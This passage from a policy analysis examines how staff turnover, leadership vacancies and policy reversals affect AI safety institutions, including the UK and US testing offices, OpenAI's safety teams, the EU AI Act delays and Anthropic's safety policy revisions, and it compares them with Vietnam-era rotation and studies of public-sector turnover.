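No government repealed a rule that its predecessor had made, so these delays are not policy churn. Voluntary testing has lasted for three years, partly because nobody kept the promise to replace it. That has given the institute more time to learn what voluntary access can achieve than American officials had to learn from most of their recent chip rules, but it has also left the institute in the same weak position in every negotiation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

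### Why the institute survived

AISI describes itself as a start-up inside government, and its faster hiring and separate scientific leadership probably helped make changes of director less disruptive. But this design offers little protection against ministers, who have already narrowed the institute's remit and moved it between departments.

Funding matters because it pays for a team large enough to keep a programme going when a few specialists leave. But the American office kept producing useful assessments on far less money, including one of the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute. Funding also depends partly on political support, since any of the three governments could have cut the budget.

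Agreement between the parties is therefore the most likely explanation. A Conservative prime minister created the institute and two Labour ones kept it. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the institute with Burnham in September 2026, he asked about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model. Burnham invited MPs from all parties to join the discussion on AI.

But the three prime ministers came from only two parties, so the institute, like the American office, has faced just one change of governing party. The American office's new leaders openly disliked the safety agenda they inherited, while Starmer's government broadly shared Sunak's agenda. Nobody yet knows how the British institute would cope with a hostile government. Burnham moved it to another department within weeks of taking office, and a prime minister who opposed its work could probably close it about as quickly.

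## What the cases share and how well the Vietnam comparison holds

Of the five AI cases, only the British institute had no dissolved team, reversed policy or long leadership vacancy. The table compares all five with the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Its fifth column lists only documented losses.

| Case | Did people leave? | Did a unit close? | Did policy reverse? | Documented losses | What survived |
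|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Nearly everyone, within about a year | No | Hardly, before 1968 | One company's knowledge of enemy positions; advisers' relationships | District reports; the military strategy |
| Afghanistan | Most, within about a year | No | Deadlines kept changing | Knowledge of earlier orders, which led to duplicate trucks | A few veteran analysts, whom newcomers ignored |
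| 2023 executive order | Political leaders | No | Yes, with a partial return in 2026 | Compulsory reports from AI developers | Technical guides; most rules for agencies' own AI |
| US testing office | Directors; no count of other staff | No, but its name changed twice | Partly: a narrower mandate and limits on publishing | No technical knowledge, as far as is known | Tests, comparable scores, work with Britain |
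| US chip export rules | Holders of 10 of the 12 top posts in the unit that writes the rules | One office stood empty | Repeatedly, mostly under the same leaders | Nine officials with a decade or more at the bureau | Broad limits on sales to China since 2022 |
| OpenAI | Many safety leaders; nearly half the AGI safety staff in 2024, by one estimate | Three teams; OpenAI denies closing a fourth | Priorities changed | A four-year research programme; an outside evaluator's main contact | The safety framework; research that continued elsewhere |
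| UK institute | Directors and some senior staff; no full count | No, but it moved between departments | No, though its remit narrowed | None | Three years of hacking tests |

Both wars offer documented examples of people forgetting something useful. The training command in Kabul bought trucks twice because its new staff didn't know about the first order. The AI cases offer no public example like this. American officials wrote the rules for agencies' own use of AI twice, but they knew about the first version and chose to replace it. Most of the documented losses in AI are things leaders decided to stop.

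This difference may partly reflect how closely each case was examined. An inspector general audited the spending in Afghanistan, but nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of OpenAI's safety teams or the American testing office, so forgotten lessons there could easily have stayed hidden.

The cases are also a poor sample for estimating how much harm turnover usually does. Journalists write about departures when something seems to have gone wrong, and seldom when a team of specialists leaves and its replacements do fine. Studies that cover many governments or agencies are a better guide, although none of those below is about AI.

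### Elections and schools in Brazil

Bad management may cause both staff departures and poor performance, so simply comparing organisations with high and low turnover can exaggerate the harm that departures do. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) addresses this problem with a regression discontinuity design, comparing Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost a mayoral election with those where it narrowly won. The two groups should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably a result of the change of party.

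Incoming parties brought in new junior and senior staff across several public services. In an earlier draft, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) estimated that a change of party raised the share of headmasters replaced within a year by 28 percentage points, and the share of teachers by 11. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 47th or 48th percentile. This loss is about a third of the gain from some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes.

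Municipalities run about two thirds of Brazil's primary schools. In local schools outside the mayor's control, neither staffing nor test scores changed, so a local recession or crime wave cannot explain the fall in scores in municipal schools. A shortage of money cannot explain it either, because municipalities with a new party temporarily spent a larger share of their budgets on education. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the fall. Staff also reported fewer programmes for pupils, less training and less cooperation with colleagues, so the disruption itself probably lowered scores too.

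In the system the study examined, politicians control jobs well below the top. About 60% of headmasters in municipal schools were political appointees, and a third of teachers worked on contracts without job security. As far as outsiders can tell, neither the American nor the British government replaced the technical staff of its AI institute on anything like that scale. The study's design also cannot fully separate the effect of losing experienced people from the effect of bringing in newcomers whom the mayor chose for political reasons.

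The harm does not appear everywhere. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores in Chile using the same method. Despite the title, Gallegos concludes that the effect across both countries is only weakly negative. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, finds that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff and disrupt services before they leave, so some of the disorder that people blame on new leaders may have started under the old ones.

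Reducing turnover does not guarantee better work. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) studies the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced exams for some US federal jobs. In the customs service, the reform lowered turnover and brought in people with better professional backgrounds, but it did not significantly improve the cost-effectiveness of collecting revenue. Moreira and Pérez think this was partly because the service hired more people into posts the exams did not cover. The reform also did not change how top managers were appointed, and those managers may have mattered most.

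### Departures and empty posts in US agencies

American presidents can replace far fewer officials than Brazilian mayors can. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examines the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to see whether career staff leave when the president changes. It excludes the Defense Department and political appointees, nearly all of whom leave anyway.

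The effect was clearest among the roughly 7,000 top career managers in the Senior Executive Service. About 7.7% left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. Departures also rose in agencies whose usual political outlook clashed with the president's, such as liberal agencies under a Republican. Over three years, an executive had about a 20% chance of leaving an agency that the president favoured, and about a 26% chance of leaving a low-priority agency with the opposite outlook if those years included a change of president.

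A new president had very little effect on departures among lower-level staff, and those in the grades just below the executives were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them had opened up better jobs. Knowledge of how an agency works day to day therefore mostly stayed, but the managers who knew why it had made its larger decisions were more likely to leave. Bolton and colleagues did not measure how the departures affected performance.

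Their data also end long before the 2025 cuts. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025, while the agencies hired about 127,000. The workforce shrank by more than 11%, which implies that over 16% of employees left, compared with an average of 6.2% a year in the older data. The comparison is rough because the two sets of agencies differ, but the earlier stability of the career civil service did not last. The losses were uneven, from about 1% of the workforce at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education.

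A vacancy at the top of an agency is a separate problem from frequent changes of leader. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) gives two examples from Trump's first term. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, counting acting ones, but lacked a confirmed secretary for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had a single temporary leader for all four years while the post stayed officially vacant.

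For *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) asked federal executives in 2020 to rate agencies they worked with, then compared the ratings with how long each agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader. Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, with most of the drop coming in the early months. For a given length of vacancy, agencies that had gone through more leaders got slightly higher ratings.

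If the pattern applies to the American AI testing office, its fourteen months without a publicly identified director probably did more harm than the quick succession of directors in 2026. But the office may not fit the pattern, because its director does not need Senate confirmation. Also, only 9.1% of the executives completed the study's survey, and a president may leave posts empty in agencies that were already doing badly. Richardson and colleagues adjusted for the president's priorities and the skills of each agency's workforce, but such adjustments are never complete.

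Keeping the same staff through a change of policy has a drawback too. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records to voter registrations and followed more than 15,000 officials who manage government contracts. They compared each official's contracts under presidents of different parties. When the president belonged to the other party, cost overruns were about 6% larger than average, and complex contracts were more likely to run late. Surveys suggested that these officials also put in less effort and identified less with their agency's mission. A new government that keeps its predecessor's AI specialists therefore retains their knowledge, but the quality of their work may suffer.

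### How churn could weaken work on AI risk

Turnover or policy churn could weaken long-term work to reduce AI risk in at least four ways. Each is independent of the others, so a critic would have to rebut all four. But in all four cases, weaker work raises the risk from AI only if better work would have changed what companies or governments did.

**Lost tacit knowledge (plausible).** Testers leave before teaching their successors to recognise a misleading result. Benkard's airliner factory and the Brazilian schools show that staff upheaval can make an organisation perform worse. OpenAI has lost people who knew its unreleased models well, and the American export bureau has lost its most experienced officials. No public evidence shows that either has since made a mistake those people would have prevented.

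The cases so far don't show that turnover damages relationships with companies, though a company that trusted one official may share less with the next. The American testing office announced agreements with three more developers in May 2026, just after it had changed directors twice. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from the British institute, which had much steadier leadership. Companies seem to respond more to their own interests and to political pressure than to who runs the office. The best example of a broken relationship is OpenAI's dismissal of the person who dealt with its outside evaluator, but nobody has shown that the evaluator learned less as a result.

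In the wars, commanders who stayed for six months or a year favoured work they could finish before going home, and short tenures could plausibly have the same effect in AI governance. Temporary leaders of civilian agencies may do the opposite, keeping existing programmes running and leaving the hard problems to a successor. Richardson and colleagues describe an acting head of the federal personnel office who inherited a backlog of retirement claims that staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and needed the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, so an acting head could not have seen it through.

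Frequent changes of director could have the same effect on an AI testing office, which would keep running its current tests but put off harder projects, such as building realistic networks for models to attack. The American office does not clearly fit this pattern, since it kept tracking models over several generations and published new guidance on methods. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better example, because it had a four-year plan but had to ask for computing power every quarter. However, its difficulty came from how the company set budgets rather than from short tenures.

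**Firms waiting for the next reversal (plausible).** Suppose preparing for a new rule costs a company $10 million, and being unprepared when it takes effect costs $30 million. If the company thinks the rule has less than a one-in-three chance of lasting, waiting saves money on average. Each reversal makes the next rule look less likely to last. Any company that had put off preparing for the AI Diffusion rule would have been right, because the government dropped it two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. But no company is known to have delayed safety work for this reason. Lawsuits and customers also give companies reasons to do this work regardless of regulation.

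The cases give the least support to the final step of the argument, that weaker work leads to greater risk. When something went wrong, somebody usually knew about the danger already. OpenAI's executives had reportedly received internal warnings before the hacking incidents, and the American testing office had apparently examined Anthropic's models before the government restricted them. It isn't clear in either case that more experienced staff would have changed the outcome.

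Policy reversal can raise risk more directly, by removing a policy that worked. The end of compulsory reporting under the 2023 order may be an example. If officials would have acted on the reports, losing them made the country less safe, even if no institutional memory was lost. It is impossible to know whether officials would have acted, because the reporting system never ran long enough.

### How AI departures differ from rotation

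Nearly everyone in Vietnam served a scheduled tour. An officer and his superiors knew from the first day roughly when he would leave, so the Army could plan a handover. People leave AI organisations because they disagree with the leadership, lose a political patron, get a better offer or lose their jobs, often at short notice. Fewer leave in any one year, but each departure may do more damage. Burns and Fall, for instance, had little or no time with a predecessor.

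Rotation in Vietnam also removed people regardless of their opinions, whereas departures over policy depend on them. If the staff who worry most about catastrophic risk resign from a company, those who stay will on average worry less, and the company may become less likely to notice a danger even if it fills every vacancy immediately. This could matter because in March's simulation, turnover improved the organisation's beliefs only when newcomers brought different views. An administration that rejects candidates because they once worked for a company it dislikes may lose some of that benefit.

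The two kinds of turnover also call for different remedies. The Army could have lengthened the tour by changing its own rules, at least for career officers, while no single office controls departures from AI jobs. A government can raise salaries, but it cannot match pay packages worth millions or order researchers to keep working for a company whose priorities they reject.

### Knowledge that stays in the field

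What an adviser in Vietnam learned about one district's officials was almost useless anywhere else. But AI specialists usually move to another organisation that works on similar problems, so the field can keep learning even as each organisation loses people. For example, former members of Superalignment continued their research at Anthropic.

Governments have less reason for comfort, because a tester who joins an AI company still understands dangerous models but now works for an organisation that the government is trying to assess. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, predicted that specialists displaced from NIST might gather at a few companies or start their own. He compared the roughly 500 people then facing dismissal with the 205 who received AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison overstates the danger, because many of the 500 worked on semiconductors or other subjects,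 and NIST dismissed far fewer people than planned. Nobody has published a study of where those who left went.

AI turnover most resembles the loss of an adviser in Vietnam when the person leaving did confidential work on one company's models, because the knowledge is specific to one place and loses most of its use outside it.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly, which reduces the harm from turnover, as a simple model of knowledge as a stock can show. Suppose departures remove 20% of an office's knowledge each year. If another 5% of what remains would go out of date anyway, the combined loss is 24% a year, because 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The stock settles at about 4.2 years' worth of learning, 79% below the 20 it would reach without departures.

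Now suppose that 40% of what staff know goes out of date each year. Departures raise the yearly loss only from 40% to 52%, and the stock of knowledge falls 23%, from 2.5 years' worth to 1.9. An office in a fast-moving field loses less when people leave because much of what they know would soon have been useless. A newcomer from a leading company may also know more about the latest models than a government tester with three years' service.

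The 40% figure is only an assumption, and different kinds of knowledge age at different speeds. The answer to a particular hacking puzzle may be worthless within a year. Knowing why the British institute abandoned such puzzles for simulated networks is likely to stay useful much longer, as is knowing how to negotiate access with a company or how an earlier test gave a false result. People seldom write down this longer-lasting knowledge. Newcomers with up-to-date technical knowledge still won't know the office's own history.

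### When people leave and when policies change

In Vietnam the personnel changed but the strategy hardly did, whereas the same few leaders kept changing the chip rules. Vietnam is therefore a poor argument for keeping AI policies stable, because the analysts who doubted the military strategy in 1967 would have welcomed a reversal.

Some reversals in AI policy probably corrected mistakes, such as the switch from computing power to tested ability as the threshold for government attention. Others, such as the relaxation of the H20 restriction, came out of trade negotiations. For each change, it is useful to ask whether officials had learned anything about the old policy before they dropped it.

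The Vietnam comparison holds up better on experienced people's lack of influence than on lost memory. In Saigon, Kabul and Washington and at OpenAI, people with relevant experience were still there but could not persuade those in charge. Kaplan defended the one-year tour by arguing that the Army had no good alternative. Governments are in a similar position, since they cannot make AI specialists stay for ten years and a few years of good work may be the most they can expect.

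### If the next few years matter most

Some people who worry about AI expect the most dangerous period to come soon. If that period lasts three years, a three-month vacancy takes up about 8% of it, compared with 2.5% of a ten-year period. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall's departure had left the American testing office without a permanent head. The office still had no permanent head sixteen weeks later, which is about 10% of three years.

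Those percentages can be too low for projects that take time to set up. Let T be the length of the critical period, s the time a project needs before it produces anything useful, and v the delay. The share of useful time lost is

v / (T − s)

With T at 36 months and v at 3, a project that is useful from the start loses 8% of its useful time. One that needs 18 months of preparation loses 17%, and one that needs 30 months loses half. Building a difficult test network could easily fall in this range.

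But a vacancy at the top seldom stops all work. By the estimates of Richardson and colleagues, three months without a confirmed leader would lower an agency's rating by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The American testing office kept assessing models while it had no permanent director. The 8% is closer to the share of time when nobody has full authority to start new projects or argue for the office in Washington. If a single crucial decision is equally likely to come at any point in the three years, it has an 8% chance of coming during the vacancy, so a few vacancies would do a great deal of harm even though most would do little.

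Short timelines also change which losses matter. A programme that needs a decade to show results, such as training a new generation of government specialists, can do little in a three-year emergency, so cancelling it does much less harm in that period than losing the people who can test this year's models. In the earlier illustration, an office that lost half its knowledge each year for three years needed seven more years to get most of the way back, which is longer than the emergency would last.

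Nobody knows how long the critical period will last. If it is equally likely to last three years or twenty, a ten-year programme keeps roughly half of its expected value, which may be enough to justify it. A government that gave up every slow project because it expected a short period would also be badly placed if the period turned out to be long.

Short timelines strengthen the case for correcting bad policies quickly, since a mistake that lasts eighteen months takes up half of a three-year timeline. They also leave less time to find out whether a policy is a mistake. Even three years is long enough for a change of government. If the period began in December 2026, a new US president would take office in January 2029, with less than a year left. If the pattern Bolton and colleagues found still holds, senior career officials would then be leaving at a higher rate than usual.

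## Laws, written commitments and staffing practices meant to outlast the people

The president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to revoke every executive order on AI on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's. Laws, companies' written commitments and staffing rules can make work on AI risk depend less on who is in charge. Laws and commitments mainly protect against policy churn, and staffing rules mainly against the loss of institutional memory.

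### Why a statute is harder to undo than an order

A president can cancel an executive order by signing another one. Repealing a statute requires the House and the Senate to pass the same bill, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In early 2025 the Senate's rules also required 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed seven other senators to repeal a law that made AI developers report to the government. Reporting was the most important requirement of the 2023 order, and it would probably have survived if it had been in a statute.

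A reporting duty lasts better if Congress places it directly on companies than if Congress only allows the president to demand reports. The Defense Production Act only allowed the president to demand them, so the demands ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, even though the act was still in force. Even a duty written into law usually needs detailed rules from an agency, and Commerce had not finished its reporting rules after almost fifteen months under Biden, who wanted them.

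An administration can also neglect a law that is still in force. Congress created the semiconductor subsidies by statute in 2022, yet most of the people NIST dismissed in March 2025 worked on them. A 1998 law recognised USAID as an independent agency, but the Trump administration closed most of it in 2025 without waiting for Congress to abolish it. A statute protects an office best if Congress keeps funding the office and somebody can go to court when officials ignore the statute.

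Making laws hard to repeal protects bad rules as well as good ones. If Congress had written the 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations into law, switching to one based on tested ability would have required another law. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the duty in law and letting an agency adjust the numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure. However, a new administration can use the same discretion to weaken the rule.

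### Bills to establish the US testing office

The Commerce Department set up the American testing office, so a future secretary could close it without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the office in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, a period that includes the start of a new presidential term in January 2029.

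An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money separately, normally each year, and it provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, slightly more than the British institute receives, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire.

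After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte expected more work on the budget before the bill reached the House floor.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also published a broader draft earlier that month. It would establish the office in law and add provisions on frontier models, but also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

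Broad bills have moved more slowly than the narrow one. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for AI legislation in March 2026, but no federal framework had made it out of committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Yet *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

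Combining the two aims could make policy less stable overall. California and New York already require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. If the final law overrode those requirements, Congress would protect a federal office that depends on companies' cooperation while suspending mandatory state rules.

A law establishing the office would have helped most in February 2025, when staff had reason to fear that it would close. It would not have prevented the fourteen-month gap between publicly identified directors unless it also set a deadline for choosing one. It would have prevented the 2026 limits on publishing only if it required the office to publish its results, and that requirement could expose findings about hacking or weapons that should stay secret.

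### The EU AI Act and its postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every EU country, is a test of whether AI rules last longer once they are law. No single election can reverse the Act in a day, because the Commission has to propose any amendment and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree to it.

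The Act's rules were due to start in stages. The most demanding ones apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

A company can show that it complies with the high-risk rules by following official technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Some national governments were also late setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

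On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and Council made those the fixed starting dates, which gave companies more certainty. The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council followed on 29 June.

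| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the first group of high-risk rules would have started. Changing the dates had taken 250 days, whereas Trump revoked the 2023 order with one signature. The slower process gave companies and critics time to object, and the institutions had to give reasons. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed late standards and late national authorities, and argued that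 keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

But for those eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. Those that waited saved money that companies preparing on time had spent early, so the delay gave companies a reason to wait next time as well. The high-risk rules also generally exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Companies now have an extra 12 or 16 months to launch systems that will qualify for this exemption.

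The EU kept to its timetable for the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce rules requiring developers of the most advanced models to address risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). The American reporting duty ended when the 2023 executive order was revoked. The comparison favours legislation over executive orders, although the EU's powers are too new to judge by results.

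The delay happened because the EU had passed a law that depended on technical standards nobody had written yet. It also had little to do with turnover or forgetting. In October 2026 the standards bodies published one of these standards, on quality management, but the rest were still under development. If they aren't ready by late 2027, the EU will have to decide again whether to postpone, and a second postponement would look much more like policy churn.

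The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has the opposite worry, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. If so, entrenchment has protected a bad rule, since lawmakers found it easier to postpone the requirements than to fix them. "Cosmetic" is a little harsh, however, because the Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to train their staff in AI, moved machinery under a separate law and banned AI tools for making fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

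### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can change its own rules faster than a legislature can change the law. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. It defined the first sets in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, since the models that would need them were still several generations away.

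According to the original policy, this system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence and reports that version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of the policy's versions, with notes on most of the changes.

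| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First conditional promises, including the implied pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
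| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; new public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause if it wants to |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An outside trust gains power over the choice of external reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Most of the revisions were small, and some corrected flaws. Before version 2.0, for example, Anthropic had completed a round of tests three days late and thought the extra time had improved them. The much larger change in February 2026 replaced a pause that the policy could require with one that Anthropic was "free to" choose.

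In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
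- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was not yet possible.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances.

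Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had argued for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including its key commitments, if competitors did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

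Critics took the promise more literally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from any AI company are worthless. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't follow, but it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

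The old policy gave Anthropic the right to revise it, so the company did not break its own rules by rewriting them. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company and competitors keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in that situation. The policy did have some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required them, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. That same month, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard that came with them.

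Anthropic changed the policy without dissolving a safety team, and the change had nothing to do with lost institutional memory. Karnofsky knew the old rules well, and the company kept earlier versions of the policy online, some with the changes marked. These records let outsiders see what had changed, but they did not preserve the commitment.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was to last six weeks, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he might extend it in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had been facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, according to *Anthropic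 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

This shows that a company can pause without a standing promise to do so. However, it is a narrower step than the one in the 2023 policy, because it delays the release of models rather than their training. It also depends on the current leaders' judgement, and their successors could decide differently. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary steps are insufficient, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation.

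Anthropic has done reasonably well on its non-binding goals so far. It wanted an automated system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress, which is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

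A more precise pledge of computing power might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team insist on its share, but managers could still have rewritten the pledge, as Anthropic did with its policy. A commitment is harder to rewrite when someone outside the company's management has to agree. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy moved slightly in that direction by giving the trust power to approve the external reviewers. However, requiring outside agreement also makes it slower to remove a rule that turns out to be foolish.

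### Longer tours that overlap

Laws and written commitments need people who know how to carry them out. SIGAR compares staffing to a chain in which an agency has to recruit good people, train them, keep them and make sure they pass on what they know. If an agency fixed only one of these steps, its staffing would still fail at another.

Ronald Neumann proposes that senior diplomats and generals stay for at least three years and the leaders below them for at least two, with staggered tours so that newcomers can learn from those who remain. If arrivals were evenly spread, the average time that people in post had already served would rise from six months under one-year tours to a year for the subordinate leaders and eighteen months for the senior ones.

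Staggering departures helps even if tours stay the same length. The embassy in Kabul lost about 80% of its staff each summer. If the same people had served one-year tours that ended at different times, about a quarter would have left every three months, and each newcomer would have joined colleagues who mostly knew the work. With two-year tours, an eighth would have left every three months.

No war has tested the whole proposal. The Army staggered arrivals in Vietnam, but without longer tours this was evidently not enough. Longer tours without staggering would also leave a gap, since everyone could still go home in the same summer.

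In Afghanistan, Neumann's system might have saved many of the relationships that advisers had to rebuild each year. It would also have kept unsuitable people in place for longer. Neumann recalls some badly suited diplomats who had volunteered for the pay or to escape a failing marriage. Longer postings can also discourage good candidates, as the Army's leaders feared in 1965.

AI organisations can't order anyone to stay for three years, but they could pay a bonus to those who do and stagger the end dates of recruits' contracts. When a departure is planned, they could also have the successor start before the predecessor leaves. Even a month's overlap would have given Chris Fall more to start with at the American testing office, but that would have required his predecessor to still be there.

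### Exit memos and former staff on call

Written handovers take far fewer resources than longer tours. SIGAR was surprised to find that very few people assigned to Afghanistan had been required, or had the time, to leave anything for their successors. It recommends that everyone leaving a post write a detailed memo on continuing problems, useful contacts and lessons learned. The memos would go into a searchable database, and replacements would have to read them. USAID told SIGAR that it already had a process for such memos, but the process was voluntary.

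This remedy addresses the best-documented failure in either war, because a short note could have prevented the duplicate order of cargo trucks in Kabul. A searchable database might also have led officials to USAID's forgotten 1988 study. SIGAR offers no evidence that memos improved results, but preventing even one such mistake in many years would justify writing them.

Exit memos carry little tacit knowledge. People leaving after a dispute may write little, and those who expect a journalist or court to read their memo will probably leave out their frankest judgements. At an AI company, the most useful notes would concern unreleased models, so only a few colleagues could see them. Exit memos might still have helped OpenAI's remaining staff continue Tomek Korbak's unfinished investigation.

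An organisation can also stay in touch with experienced people when they are not working for it. SIGAR found that neither the State Department nor USAID kept track of employees who had resigned on good terms, and it suggested a database so they could be invited back. It thought more highly of USAID's existing "bullpen" of several dozen experienced advisers who already had medical and security clearance. They received no pay between assignments but could deploy within days.

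A group of former diplomats proposed a reserve of 1,000 people at an estimated $42 million a year, or $42,000 each. The State Department thought half that budget would be more realistic. An AI testing office could try the same idea with a few dozen former staff, who could return to help test a difficult model or explain an old result. AI specialists would probably cost more than diplomats, and many would by then be working for the companies whose models the office tests, so the office would have to exclude them from some of the work for which it most needed them.

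### Career officials and fixed terms

Bolton and colleagues found that political appointees usually leave with the president who chose them, while most career officials stay. The American testing office partly fits this pattern, since its technical work continued while its directors changed.

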